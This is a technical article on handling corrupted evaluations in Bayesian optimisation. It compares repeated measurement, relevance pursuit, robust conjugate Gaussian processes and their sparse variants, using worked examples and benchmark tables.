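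Knowing how failures affect scores can also help. If they can only lower a score, as when training stops early, the filter can flag only values that are too low and keep all the high ones. If they can also raise a score, re-evaluating a surprisingly high value is safer than deleting it.

### Measuring again

Repeated measurement needs no assumption about how smooth the objective is. The simplest scheme is to measure each setting several times and record the median, which is safe as long as most of the measurements at that setting are correct. The table shows how often corrupted measurements form a majority if faults are independent.

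| Measurements per setting | At risk, 10% contamination | At risk, 20% contamination | Settings tried in 90 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 90 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 10.4% | 30 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 18 |

At 10% contamination, the median of three evaluations is at risk in 2.8% of cases, when at least two of the three are corrupted, but it requires three times as many evaluations. The 2.8% is an upper limit on how often the median is wrong, because two errors in opposite directions leave the correct value in the middle. The mean of three gives much less protection, since a single error is enough to shift it.

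With a budget of 90 evaluations, measuring each setting once gives 9 corrupted values on average. Taking the median of three measurements per setting leaves fewer than one setting at risk on average, but the search tries only 30 settings instead of 90. In a problem with many inputs, trying fewer settings could easily do more harm than the corrupted values.

Measuring each setting twice, and a third time only when the first two measurements disagree, takes fewer evaluations than always measuring three times. At 10% contamination it averages at most 2.19 evaluations per setting, and the risk is still 2.8%. The first two measurements must be precise enough for a disagreement to stand out from ordinary noise.

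Repeating only the measurements that matter most takes even fewer evaluations. Repeating each new best value protects the incumbent and the final recommendation against false highs. If 100 values arrived in random order, only about five would be new bests, although a search that keeps improving will produce more. False lows need a different trigger, such as a value far below its leave-one-out prediction. This trigger may miss an isolated false low, because the surrogate's prediction there is too uncertain for the value to look surprising.

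## Can the model learn a separate noise level for each observation?

A Gaussian process (GP) can learn a separate noise level for each observation, as long as something stops it from treating ordinary noise as corruption. Relevance pursuit, which Ament and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024 and revised in January 2025, adds extra noise variance only to a few suspicious observations. In several of their optimisation tests, searches using it performed almost as well as searches given only correct values. It is less reliable when corrupted observations are consistent with one another.

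### Extra variance for suspicious observations

The standard model gives every observation the same noise variance σ². Relevance pursuit adds a variance ρᵢ that belongs to observation i alone:

yᵢ ~ N(f(xᵢ), σ² + ρᵢ)

An observation with ρᵢ = 0 counts in full, while one with a very large ρᵢ has almost no influence. The noise is still normal, so the usual formulas for the posterior remain exact once each ρᵢ is added to σ² on the diagonal of the covariance matrix. Expected improvement (EI) and the other acquisition functions need no changes, and the model avoids the approximations that Student-t noise requires.

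With everything else fixed, the best ρᵢ has a closed form. Let e be the gap between the recorded value and its leave-one-out prediction, and let v be the variance of that prediction, including σ². The log marginal likelihood depends on ρᵢ only through

−½ e² / (v + ρᵢ) − ½ log(v + ρᵢ)

This is highest when v + ρᵢ = e². A variance cannot be negative, so

ρᵢ = max(e² − v, 0)

Suppose the leave-one-out prediction is 0.3 with a variance of 0.04. If the recorded value is 3, the gap is 2.7, so ρ = 2.7² − 0.04 = 7.25. If the recorded value is 0.4, the squared gap is 0.01, which is less than the variance, so ρ = 0.

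The extra variance removes almost all of the error's effect on the prediction. If 0.01 of that 0.04 is noise, the 3 would move a standard GP's prediction at this input from 0.3 to 2.3, but with ρ = 7.25 it moves the prediction only to 0.31. Larger errors have even less effect, because the optimal ρ grows with the square of the gap. The table shows this for a value recorded between two correct values of 0, each half a length-scale away.

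| Recorded value | Best ρ | Rise in log-likelihood | Prediction without ρ | Prediction with ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 8.7 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 25 | 265 | 3.9 | 0.007 |

Giving the 5 its own variance also stops it from influencing the shared noise variance and the length-scale, without changing how the surrogate treats correct observations.

Relevance pursuit can also discount an isolated value, which Student-t noise did not do. For a false high of 3 with no neighbours, the leave-one-out prediction is the prior mean of 0 with a variance of 1.01, so ρ is 7.99. The predicted mean at that input falls from 2.97 to 0.33, and the standard deviation rises from 0.10 to 0.94. An isolated false low of −3 gets the same ρ. EI one length-scale away from it is then about 60% of its value at an unexplored input, so the search can return to the area. With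 the standard GP, the ratio is 1/1,900.

However, the log-likelihood rises by only 2.9 in these isolated cases, so the decision depends heavily on how many outliers the user expects. The formula also gives the same result whether an observation of 3 is a real discovery or a false one, but the higher standard deviation makes the search more likely to evaluate nearby points, which can show whether the discovery is real.

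### Searching for the outliers

If the closed form were applied to every observation, it would add unnecessary variance to about 32% of the correct values, even with perfect hyperparameters, because that many lie more than one standard deviation from their leave-one-out prediction. Ament and colleagues therefore limit the number of observations with a nonzero ρ. Trying every possible set would take too long, so they use a greedy search, which makes the best available change at each step.

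The forward search works as follows:

1. Start with an empty set of suspected outliers and fit an ordinary GP.
2. For each observation outside the set, use the closed form to find its best ρ and the resulting rise in log marginal likelihood.
3. Add the observation with the largest rise, or several at once to save time.
4. Refit the variances of all observations in the set, usually along with the length-scales and other hyperparameters, and save the fitted model.
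5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the set reaches the largest size under consideration.

In the example of a 5 between two 0s, the rise is 265 for the 5 and 213 for each 0, so the search correctly starts with the 5. The rise for each 0 is also large because a smooth curve that climbs from 0 to 5 within half a length-scale should keep climbing. Given one 0 and the 5, the surrogate predicts 7.4 at the location of the other 0.

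The forward search in BoTorch ranks observations by ρ instead of by the rise in likelihood. Here ρ is 54 for each 0 and 25 for the 5, so the search first selects a 0, which is a correct observation. It adds the 5 next, and after the refit the best ρ for the selected 0 is zero again. The advantage over methods that delete data is that a wrongly suspected observation stays in the dataset and can regain its full weight.

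Masking can cause lasting mistakes. De Boi and Van Soom (2026), in *What Can a Gaussian Process Design Test?*, call it a well-known difficulty for methods that check observations one at a time. Suppose a recurring fault returns 5 twice at the same input, again with a correct 0 on each side. Each false value makes the other look plausible, so giving extra variance to either one raises the likelihood by only 30, compared with 245 for either 0. With the other hyperparameters fixed, the forward search gives extra variance to both correct values and then stops, having accepted both false ones. Giving extra variance to the two false values instead would have produced a log-likelihood about 10 higher, but the search never tries that pair.

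The backward search instead starts with all observations in the set, fits their variances together, removes the observations with the smallest ρ, and refits. Because every variance is free at the start, the search can give extra variance to both false values at once, though it may not. Ament and colleagues found that the forward search did slightly better with few outliers and the backward search did better with very many. According to the BoTorch documentation, the forward search is generally faster, particularly when the maximum number of outliers is small.

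### How many outliers?

Either search produces a series of models with different numbers of suspected outliers, and the user rarely knows the right number. Relevance pursuit chooses among them by Bayesian model comparison, scoring each set S by

log p(y | S, ρ*) + log p(S)

where ρ* contains the fitted variances and p(S) is a prior that favours small sets. Ament and colleagues use an exponential prior on the number of outliers. If its mean is m, each additional outlier lowers the score by 1/m, so a user who expects more corruption penalises it less.

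The prior matters a lot because the likelihood alone does not penalise a larger set. Freeing one more variance never lowers the best achievable likelihood, since that variance can stay at zero. A full Bayesian comparison would average the likelihood over all plausible values of ρ, which would penalise unnecessary flexibility. Relevance pursuit instead uses the likelihood at the best-fitting ρ.

The procedure then keeps only the model with the highest score. If two models are almost equally probable, the surrogate's predictions leave out the rejected one, so their uncertainty is too small for a search that should test both. Ament and colleagues suggest averaging the candidate models' predictions as an extension.

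### What the theory covers

Ament and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the log marginal likelihood is strongly concave in the extra variances after a change of variable. A strongly concave function has a single peak, so an optimiser cannot get stuck at a worse one. They replace each ρᵢ with a number sᵢ between 0 and 1:

ρᵢ = κᵢ [1/(1 − sᵢ) − 1]

Here κᵢ is the prior variance at that input plus σ². When sᵢ = 0 there is no extra variance, when sᵢ = ½ the total variance doubles, and as sᵢ approaches 1 the observation's influence approaches zero.

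The case of a single observation shows why this helps. Its leave-one-out variance is just κ, so the log-likelihood becomes, apart from a constant,

−½ (e²/κ)(1 − s) + ½ log(1 − s)

The first part is linear in s and the second is strongly concave, so their sum is strongly concave. As a function of the original ρ, it flattens out when ρ is large and is not concave everywhere.

With several observations, the proof requires the covariances between them to be small. In each row of the covariance matrix, the off-diagonal entries must add up to less than about 22% of the diagonal entry. For the squared-exponential kernel with a prior variance of 1 and noise variance of 0.01, this means no two observations can be less than about 1.7 length-scales apart. A further condition limits the sum of the squared recorded values. For 20 standardised values, it holds only if all observations are at least about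 three length-scales apart. At that distance, each observation gives almost no information about the others, which leaves little basis for detecting outliers. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the likelihood may well be concave in more useful cases that the theorem does not cover.

Concavity leads to a guarantee for the greedy search. If the best set of r outliers would improve the log-likelihood by some amount, the greedy choice achieves at least a fraction

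1 − e^(−m/M)

of that amount, for r up to half the number of observations. Here m and M are lower and upper limits on the curvature of the likelihood in terms of s (this m is unrelated to the prior mean above). The conditions require m to be below 1 and M to exceed 1/(1 − s_max)², where s_max is the largest s allowed. If ρ may reach nine times an observation's ordinary variance, s_max is 0.9 and M exceeds 100, so the guaranteed fraction is less than 1%. The theorem helps explain why a greedy search is a sensible approach, but its numerical assurance is very weak.

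Its scope is also narrow. It assumes fixed length-scales, σ² and other hyperparameters, although the method usually refits them at each step. It covers orthogonal matching pursuit, a close relative of the forward search that ranks observations by the gradient of the likelihood, but not the backward search. It compares only likelihoods, so it neither shows that the chosen observations are corrupted nor bounds the regret of a search.

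The change of variable also helps in practice outside these conditions. In one example where all the hyperparameters varied together, the optimiser stopped at a log marginal likelihood of about 98 with the original ρ and about 1,139 with s, under the same strict stopping rule.

### Tests on regression

The regression tests show the method's strength and its trouble with clusters. Ament and colleagues reused the datasets and outlier types from the tests by Altamirano and colleagues, with 20 repetitions. Each cell below gives the mean absolute error of a standard GP, then that of relevance pursuit.

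| Outliers | Synthetic | Boston | Energy | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.089, 0.089 | 0.208, 0.208 | 0.031, 0.030 | 0.015, 0.014 |
| Both directions | 0.35, 0.09 | 0.68, 0.28 | 0.56, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.01 |
| Downwards only | 1.17, 0.27 | 0.86, 0.34 | 0.71, 0.03 | 0.84, 0.03 |
| Clustered | 0.180, 0.200 | 0.249, 0.248 | 0.030, 0.030 | 0.018, 0.016 |

For scattered outliers, relevance pursuit often restored almost all the accuracy of a fit to clean data. It did no noticeable harm when there were no outliers, although a later comparison on clean data, covered in the next section, was less favourable. With clustered outliers in the synthetic data, it was slightly less accurate than the standard GP, and its uncertainty estimates were much worse. The average negative log-density of the test values was 9.7, compared with 0.67 for the standard GP, which means that it made wrong predictions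 with too much confidence, a pattern that masking would produce.

Student-t noise is the natural alternative to relevance pursuit when errors are common. Ament and colleagues compared the two on two standard test functions, adding noise from a very heavy-tailed Student-t distribution to a growing share of the observations. The GP with Student-t noise predicted better than relevance pursuit only when that share exceeded 40%, even though its noise model matched the form of the added errors.

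Which method is more accurate depends on the share of corrupted observations. In another comparison, on a function with 10 inputs, 15% of observations had Student-t errors, and the root-mean-square error was 0.08 with relevance pursuit and 0.53 with the Student-t model. When every observation had Student-t errors, it was 7.8 with relevance pursuit and 4.7 with the Student-t model. Relevance pursuit looks for a few bad observations, so it is the wrong choice without a clean majority.

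### Tests in optimisation

The optimisation tests used the logarithmic version of noisy EI and ran each method 32 times, starting all methods from the same initial points. An "oracle", a standard GP that always received the uncorrupted value, showed how the search would have gone without faults. Ament and colleagues plotted the true value at the evaluated input that each surrogate rated best, which tests the final recommendation as well as the search.

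| Task | Inputs | Contamination rate | What a fault did | Result for relevance pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann function | 6 | 10%, 20% | Returned 100 | Almost as good as the oracle at both rates |
| Hartmann function | 6 | 10%, 20% | Returned a random number from −3 to 3 | Best of the methods without clean data, but behind the oracle at 20% |
| Hartmann function | 6 | 10%, 20% | Returned the function's value at a random input | Similar to the row above |
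| Support vector machine (SVM) | 3 | 10% | Left 100 to 1,000 of 50,000 training examples | Competitive with the oracle |
| Image classifier (CNN) | 5 | 10% | Left 100 to 1,000 training batches | Behind a power transform, which also beat the oracle |
| Rover route | 20 | 20% | Stopped the rover at a random point | Performed well |

The Hartmann function, a standard test problem, is usually minimised. If that form was used here, converting it to maximisation turns the constant 100 into −100, an extreme false low. This is also the easiest fault to spot, because the converted function's true values lie between 0 and about 3.3.

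The random numbers from −3 to 3 are harder. Half of them fall inside the function's range, and many of these are false highs because most of the domain has values near zero. The GP with Student-t noise came second in this test. If the function takes a corrupted value elsewhere, only nearby evaluations can show that the value is wrong. With at most 40 evaluations in six dimensions, few are close together, which probably explains why no method matched the oracle at 20% contamination in this test.

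The other three tasks mostly produced false lows. The SVM task tuned three settings of a model for medical-scan data, and the CNN task tuned five training settings for recognising handwritten digits. In the rover task, 20 numbers described a route past obstacles, and a breakdown usually reduced the reward. The rover result is encouraging because Bayesian optimisation is difficult with 20 inputs, though the search had about 150 evaluations.

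In the CNN experiment, a standard GP fitted to power-transformed values beat both relevance pursuit and the oracle, which never saw a corrupted value. The transform reshapes the recorded values to look more normally distributed. Resistance to outliers cannot explain a win over a search with clean data. The likelier reason is that classifier accuracies are badly skewed, so a standard GP fits them poorly even when they are all correct. The oracle is therefore a benchmark for one kind of surrogate, not an upper limit on performance. A user with skewed scores may gain more from a transform than from any treatment of outliers.

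These tests included Student-t noise but not the filter by Martinez-Cantin and colleagues, which had worked better than Student-t noise in earlier tests. They also used the backward search with the original ρ, so neither the concavity result nor the greedy guarantee applies to the version tested.

### Faults that depend on the input

When relevance pursuit assigns extra variance to an observation, it uses the observation's location only through the leave-one-out prediction. This suits a sensor that fails at random. Ament and colleagues acknowledge that other methods may do better when the noise level varies across the input space, although those methods generally perform poorly when faults are scattered.

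For example, suppose nearly every large network in a neural-network tuning run times out and returns an accuracy of 30%. Because these false values are similar, their leave-one-out errors are small, and relevance pursuit will fit them as if they were correct. If one large network does finish and scores 85%, its correct result will look corrupted. A surrogate that learned where timeouts occur could avoid this mistake, as could an optimiser that simply recorded which runs had timed out.

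Ament and colleagues make a related criticism of methods that set each observation's weight from its distance to the prior mean before fitting the surrogate. These methods can give a high weight to an outlier that lies close to that mean.

### The implementation in BoTorch

BoTorch includes relevance pursuit as a surrogate that can replace its standard GP in existing code. By default, it uses the backward search with the concave form of the variances. It considers ten shares of outliers, from 0% to 100% of the data, with a prior mean of 20%. With 40 observations, these shares correspond to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 20, 30 and 40 outliers. If five observations are faulty, the model can still fit well with six suspected outliers, because the sixth can keep a ρ of zero.

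Relevance pursuit fits the hyperparameters up to ten times, so it takes longer than fitting a standard GP. In the regression tests by Ament and colleagues, it was much faster than the Student-t model on problems with 5 and 10 inputs, and took about as long on the Hartmann function. BoTorch does not yet support relevance pursuit with approximate inference, so it can't be combined there with the usual approximations for very large datasets.

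BoTorch standardises the recorded values by default before it looks for outliers, so a huge error still compresses the differences between correct values, and the refitted noise variance must compensate. BoTorch also caps ρ at 999 times an observation's ordinary variance. With a prior variance of 1, only errors beyond about 32 prior standard deviations reach that cap, and standardisation keeps errors below that size in searches with fewer than about 1,000 evaluations.

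The fitted variances can also show which observations are corrupted. *Outlier Detection and Robust GP*, a tutorial for the BoTorch-based package BoFire, takes ten points from a sine curve and replaces two of the values with 5 and −5. The fitted ρ, on the standardised scale, is 6.1 and 5.7 for those two points and exactly zero for the other eight. The model predicts −1.0 and 0.8 at the two corrupted points, both within the range of a sine curve.

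A large ρ still doesn't prove a fault, since a narrow peak can also produce one. De Boi and Van Soom classify relevance pursuit as a method that repairs a model instead of diagnosing it. An experimenter can use the list of nonzero variances to decide which settings to measure again, starting with any suspiciously high value that would be the best result so far if it were real.

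## Can suspicious values be given less weight instead of being removed?

A surrogate can give suspicious values less weight and still keep the exact formulas of a Gaussian process (GP). The robust conjugate Gaussian process (RCGP) does this by giving an observation more noise variance the further its value lies from a chosen centre. Its main weakness is the choice of centre. The original version uses the prior mean, so it can give too much weight to an outlier near the mean and too little to a correct result far from it.

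### Generalised Bayesian updating

Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies the prior by the likelihood. Generalised Bayesian updating replaces the likelihood with the exponential of a negative loss:

p(**f** | D) ∝ p(**f**) exp(−Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ))

If the loss L is the negative log-likelihood, this is the ordinary posterior. A different loss can limit the influence of extreme values without assuming a specific heavy-tailed noise distribution.

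Altamirano and colleagues build their loss from the score, the slope of the log-density with respect to the recorded value. For normal noise, the score is s = (f(x) − y)/σ². Their method, weighted score matching, looks for functions whose scores match those of the process that produced the data, and a weight w(x, y) sets how much each mismatch counts. Apart from terms that do not involve f, the loss for one observation is

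L = w²s² + 2 ∂(w²s)/∂y

This is quadratic in f, so a normal prior still gives a normal posterior. Student-t noise lacks this property, so it needs approximations.

The posterior formulas change in two ways. The noise variance of observation i becomes σ⁴/(2wᵢ²), and the recorded value receives a small correction. A constant weight of σ/√2 gives back the standard GP. Altamirano and colleagues recommend the inverse multiquadric weight:

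w(x, y) = (σ/√2) [1 + (y − γ(x))²/c²]^(−1/2)

Here γ(x) is the centre, which they set to the prior mean, and c is a soft threshold. With this weight, the noise variance of an observation is

σ² [1 + (y − γ(x))²/c²]

The noise variance doubles when the recorded value is a distance c from the centre and is multiplied by 101 at a distance of 10c. The correction to the recorded value never exceeds σ²/c, and nearly all the protection comes from the larger noise variance.

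### A bound that can still be large

Altamirano and colleagues prove that the posterior influence function, which measures how far one replaced value can change the posterior, stays bounded if the weight w(x, y) and the product |y| w(x, y)² are both bounded. The second condition requires the square of the weight to fall at least as fast as 1/|y| for extreme values. The inverse multiquadric weight meets this condition because its square falls as 1/y².

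The bound may still allow a lot of damage. The table uses the same surrogate as before, with prior mean 0, signal variance 1, noise variance 0.01 and c = 1. In the last column, the value lies between two correct values of 0, each half a length-scale away.

| Recorded value | RCGP noise variance | Isolated, standard GP | Isolated, RCGP | Between two 0s, RCGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
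| 3 | 0.10 | 2.97 | 2.73 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 9.90 | 4.98 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

An isolated value of 10 still produces a predicted mean of about 5, which is five prior standard deviations from the centre and close to the worst case. The largest shift an isolated observation can cause is about cτ/(2σ), where τ is the signal standard deviation and σ is the noise standard deviation. It occurs when the recorded value is about cτ/σ from the centre. A smaller σ makes the bound weaker. If σ were 0.01 instead of 0.1, as it might be for a computer simulation, one wrong value could shift the mean by 50.

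Relevance pursuit protects more strongly than RCGP in this example because it adds variance roughly equal to the squared distance from the leave-one-out prediction. RCGP adds only σ²/c² times the squared distance, which is a hundredth as much here.

An isolated error of moderate size therefore misleads the search almost as badly as before. At a false high of 3, the predicted mean is 2.73, compared with 0.33 under relevance pursuit. One length-scale from a false low of −3, expected improvement (EI) is 0.00012. This is three times its value with a standard GP, but only about 1/700 of its value at an unexplored input.

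### Setting the threshold and the hyperparameters

Altamirano and colleagues set the threshold c to the (1 − ε) quantile of the distances |yᵢ − m(xᵢ)|, where ε is the share of outliers the user expects (5% by default). Underestimating this share can remove most of the protection. Suppose 18 of 20 values are within 1 of the prior mean and the other two are corrupted and 5 away. With ε = 5%, c is 5, and the corrupted observations get only twice the normal noise variance. With ε = 20%, c would be less than 1, but some correct values would lose weight too.

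Altamirano and colleagues also tried choosing c by how well the model predicted each observation from the others. This worked less well, probably because a larger c lets the model fit the outliers more closely.

The method chooses the length-scale, noise variance σ² and other hyperparameters by maximising the sum of the log-densities of the recorded values under their leave-one-out predictions. The usual marginal likelihood is unsuitable because the exponential of a loss is not a probability density over the data. The leave-one-out densities use the ordinary σ² for the held-out observation, not its inflated variance, so a large error still pushes the fit towards a higher σ² or a shorter length-scale, as it does with a standard GP. The proof of bounded influence holds the hyperparameters fixed, so it does not rule this out.

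### How RCGP performed

Altamirano and colleagues tested RCGP on the regression datasets and outliers described earlier. Each cell lists the mean absolute errors of a standard GP, RCGP and a GP with Student-t noise, in that order.

| Outliers | Synthetic | Boston | Energy | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.19, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 |
| Clustered | 0.19, 0.15, 0.18 | 0.23, 0.22, 0.27 | 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.26, 0.10, 0.20 |
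| Downwards only | 1.14, 0.63, 1.06 | 0.63, 0.49, 0.52 | 0.54, 0.44, 0.42 | 0.54, 0.35, 0.41 |
| Both directions | 0.34, 0.21, 0.30 | 0.53, 0.51, 0.30 | 0.25, 0.24, 0.23 | 0.36, 0.29, 0.16 |

RCGP was at least as accurate as the standard GP in every test, including those on clean data. It did best against clustered outliers. When outliers went in both directions, Student-t noise was more accurate than RCGP on the three real datasets, but much slower. On the Boston dataset, training took 31 seconds with Student-t noise and 5 seconds with RCGP.

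Relevance pursuit looks considerably stronger than RCGP against scattered outliers. When Ament and colleagues repeated these tests with downward outliers, its error was 0.03 on both Energy and Yacht, compared with 0.44 and 0.35 for RCGP here. The two sets of runs were not identical, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

The advantage on clusters makes sense because RCGP does not compare an observation with its neighbours, so false values that agree do not make each other look more credible. In the earlier masking example, two false 5s at one input misled relevance pursuit. RCGP with c = 1 gives each 5 a noise variance of 0.26 and predicts 1.1 at that input, while a standard GP predicts 4.4.

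Altamirano and colleagues also ran Bayesian optimisation with the upper confidence bound (UCB) on four standard test functions, where each evaluation had a 20% chance of a one-sided outlier. Over 10 runs per function, RCGP had lower cumulative regret than the standard GP. A GP with Student-t noise could match RCGP but took orders of magnitude longer. Without outliers, RCGP still matched or beat the standard GP, which Altamirano and colleagues attribute to a poor match between the GP prior and the test functions. Ezzerg and colleagues later used RCGP in a UCB algorithm with proved guarantees.

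### When the weights trust the outliers

On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones index plunged just after 1 pm and quickly recovered. Altamirano and colleagues, who date the event to 17 April, fitted RCGP to that day's index with the day's average as the prior mean. RCGP reduced the weights of the crash values almost to zero. It also reduced the weights of values before 10 am, which were correct but far from the average.

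Ament and colleagues then added data from the previous trading day. These data were correct, but they moved the median close to the crash values. RCGP was centred on the median, so it gave the crash values the highest weights in the dataset and fitted the crash period worse than a standard GP did. Even with only the single day's data, the crash affected RCGP somewhat, while relevance pursuit was virtually unaffected.

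Ament and colleagues argue that a method that fixes weights before the fit has to identify outliers without using a model. This is realistic if outliers are clearly separated from correct values, such as an accuracy entered as 87 when accuracies lie between 0 and 1. It is harder when a training run stops early but records an ordinary score, because that score is not clearly separated from the correct values.

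The problem may be worse in optimisation, where the most valuable results are far from the average. Suppose two settings near the optimum have correctly recorded values of 3, and a run halfway between them, half a length-scale from each, fails and records 0. With a prior mean of 0 and c = 1, RCGP multiplies the noise variance of both correct values by ten and gives full weight to the false 0. It predicts 0.32 at the failed setting, where the true value is about 3. A standard GP predicts 0.70, so down-weighting increases the error.

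### Changing the centre or the weight

Laplante, Altamirano and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Conjugate Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Processes*, accept this criticism and add that the uncertainty estimates can be unreliable and that the rule for c can fail even when the user knows the true share of outliers. They show both problems in an example with 80 points from a sine curve, 10% of them corrupted.

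Laplante and colleagues use the order of a time series. Their model predicts each new observation from the earlier ones, and this prediction replaces the prior mean as the centre of the weighting. A gradual rise in the index then keeps its full weight, while a sudden crash is given less. In finance and weather forecasting, the method performed about as well as leading models with non-normal noise, using a fraction of the computation. With a fixed number of locations, computing time grows in proportion to the number of time steps rather than to its cube.

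A model's own predictions are a more natural centre for optimisation too, but the model may already have learned from an error. In the example of the failed run, if the two correct values of 3 count in full, the surrogate predicts 3.3 between them. Using 3.3 as the centre for the false 0 raises the final prediction from 0.32 to 2.5. In practice, the software does not know which two values are correct, and if it centres all three observations on their leave-one-out predictions, the final prediction is only 1.2, because the false 0 also makes its correct neighbours look wrong.

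The order of evaluations can also matter. Suppose an isolated setting has a true value of 0.2, but its first evaluation returns a false 3 and a repeat returns 0.2. The table shows the predicted mean after both evaluations.

| Surrogate | Predicted mean (true value 0.2) |
|---|---|
| Standard GP | 1.59 |
| RCGP centred on the prior mean of 0 | 0.46 |
| RCGP centred on the prediction before each evaluation | 1.33 |

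The prior mean is the better centre here because the true value happens to be close to it. The sequential version treats the correct value of 0.2 as suspicious because it is far from the current prediction of 2.73.

Another way to protect correct results is to give the weight a plateau. Every observation within a distance δ of the centre counts in full, and beyond that the weight falls with the remaining distance:

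w(x, y) = (σ/√2) [1 + max(|y − γ(x)| − δ, 0)²/c²]^(−1/2)

If all the data are inside the plateau, the surrogate is exactly a standard GP, so nothing is lost by using the weights. Influence is still bounded because the weight eventually falls at the same rate as before. In the failed-run example, setting δ = 3 restores full weight to the two correct values of 3, and the prediction rises from 0.32 to 0.70. It rises no further because the false 0 is also inside the plateau. The plateau also weakens the protection against larger errors. An isolated value of 10 now gives a mean of 6.7 instead of 5.

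Altamirano and colleagues suggest a one-sided weight for users who worry about errors in only one direction. This would suit tuning problems where failures can only lower a score, because very good results would keep their full weight. They also suggest fitting a simple regression model first and using it as the prior mean. Laplante and colleagues object that this requires an extra fit, and a simple model could itself be sensitive to outliers.

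### Prior means from an expert

Sinaga and colleagues ask a domain expert to identify some of the outliers and estimate what the correct values should have been. Their model allows for mistakes in both answers. It treats each label as evidence about the probability that the observation is an outlier, and each correction as a noisy measurement of the right value. The prior mean is then

m(x) = (1/n̂) Σⱼ E[δⱼ] E[μⱼ] l(x, xⱼ)

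where n̂ is the number of identified outliers, δⱼ is the probability that observation j is an outlier, μⱼ is its corrected value and l is a kernel that gives nearby corrections more influence. The recorded outliers stay in the dataset, but they are now far from the prior mean and lose weight.

As written, this formula dilutes corrections that are far apart, so with ten well-separated outliers, each correction contributes at most a tenth of its value at its own input. Sinaga and colleagues tested the method in optimisation with perfect corrections, and it helped an approximate version of RCGP more than it helped their own model. An expert who can spot an error and supply the right value could also correct the record or repeat the evaluation, so the method makes most sense when evaluations are hard to repeat and the corrections are uncertain.

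### Robustness with large datasets

The computing time for an exact GP grows with the cube of the number of observations, which makes it impractical for searches with many thousands of evaluations. Sparse GPs are faster because they summarise the data through a small number of inducing points, which are extra inputs whose function values stand in for the full dataset. The summary loses information, and the usual sparse methods do not fully include that loss in their uncertainty estimates, which can be too small where the inducing points are far from the data.

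An outlier can pull the approximate mean away from the true function, and if the surrogate is overconfident, the search is unlikely to sample the affected region again and correct the error. Robust weights reduce the outlier's effect on the mean but not the overconfidence. The robust computation-aware Gaussian process (RCaGP), which Sinaga and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, therefore combines the RCGP weights with a method that measures the approximation error.

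Let K̃ be the kernel matrix K with the RCGP noise variances added to its diagonal. An exact RCGP needs the inverse of K̃. RCaGP replaces this inverse with a cheaper approximation C, built from a limited number of computations called actions. Its predicted variance is

k(x, x) − kₓᵀCkₓ = [k(x, x) − kₓᵀK̃⁻¹kₓ] + kₓᵀ(K̃⁻¹ − C)kₓ

The expression in square brackets is the variance of the exact RCGP, which comes from limited data. The last term is the computational uncertainty, added because computation is also limited. This term is never negative, so RCaGP's variance is never smaller than that of the exact RCGP with the same hyperparameters.

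For example, at a point halfway between two correct values of 0, each half a length-scale away, the exact variance is 0.036. If the approximation uses only one of the two values, the combined variance is 0.229, the same as for an exact GP fitted to that value alone. Of this, 0.192 is computational uncertainty.

Sinaga and colleagues prove that outliers have bounded influence on RCaGP if the weight meets the same condition as for RCGP. They also prove that the combined variance, plus the noise variance, equals the worst squared prediction error over a class of functions. The second result assumes that the correction to the recorded values lies in the smooth function space defined by the kernel. They acknowledge that, for common kernels, the correction from the inverse multiquadric weight generally lies outside this space, so the theorem does not directly cover the model they tested. They suggest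 projecting the correction onto the space or designing a suitable kernel.

On the flash-crash data, RCaGP and a sparse version of RCGP had similar weights but very different predictions, and RCaGP followed the index more closely. Sinaga and colleagues take this as evidence that robust weights are not enough when the surrogate is approximate. They used only one day of data, so their test does not address the objection from the two-day version.

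### The RCaGP regression tests

The main regression tests covered four datasets, with 20 random splits into training and test data. Each model had 25 inducing points or actions. To create outliers, Sinaga and colleagues lowered 10% of the training values by three to nine standard deviations. Each cell gives the mean absolute error with outliers, then without them.

| Method | Boston | Energy | Yacht | Parkinsons |
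|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse GP | 0.75, 0.51 | 0.61, 0.41 | 0.84, 0.67 | 0.77, 0.70 |
| Computation-aware GP, no robust weights | 0.74, 0.49 | 0.56, 0.33 | 0.78, 0.51 | 0.80, 0.67 |
| Sparse RCGP | 0.53, 0.57 | 0.57, 0.61 | 0.48, 0.65 | 0.63, 0.65 |
| RCaGP | 0.48, 0.43 | 0.38, 0.39 | 0.44, 0.44 | 0.59, 0.54 |
| Sparse GP with Student-t noise | 0.96, 0.90 | 1.02, 0.97 | 0.91, 0.82 | 1.03, 0.97 |
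| Sparse relevance pursuit | 0.55, 0.82 | 0.60, 0.78 | 0.36, 0.71 | 0.64, 1.05 |

RCaGP had the lowest error on three of the four datasets with outliers, and on three of the four without. Its accuracy barely changed when outliers were present. It beat both the sparse RCGP and the computation-aware GP on all four corrupted datasets, which supports combining the two methods.

The ranking changes if the score also accounts for uncertainty. Sinaga and colleagues report the average negative log-density of the test values, where lower is better. With outliers, relevance pursuit scored better than RCaGP on Boston (1.15 against 1.27), Yacht (0.90 against 1.25) and, very slightly, Parkinsons. RCaGP was better only on Energy. However, relevance pursuit was slower on every dataset, taking 7.2 seconds on Yacht compared with 0.9 for RCaGP.

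The last two rows of the table are weak evidence about the original methods, because Sinaga and colleagues had to adapt both to sparse models. The adapted relevance pursuit was less accurate on clean data than on corrupted data for all four datasets, which is strange for a defence against outliers. In tests by Ament and colleagues, the original version was as accurate as a standard GP on clean data. The Student-t results also look like a failed fit. If the outputs are standardised, predicting the average everywhere gives an error of at most about 1, and the Student-t model did little better even on clean data.

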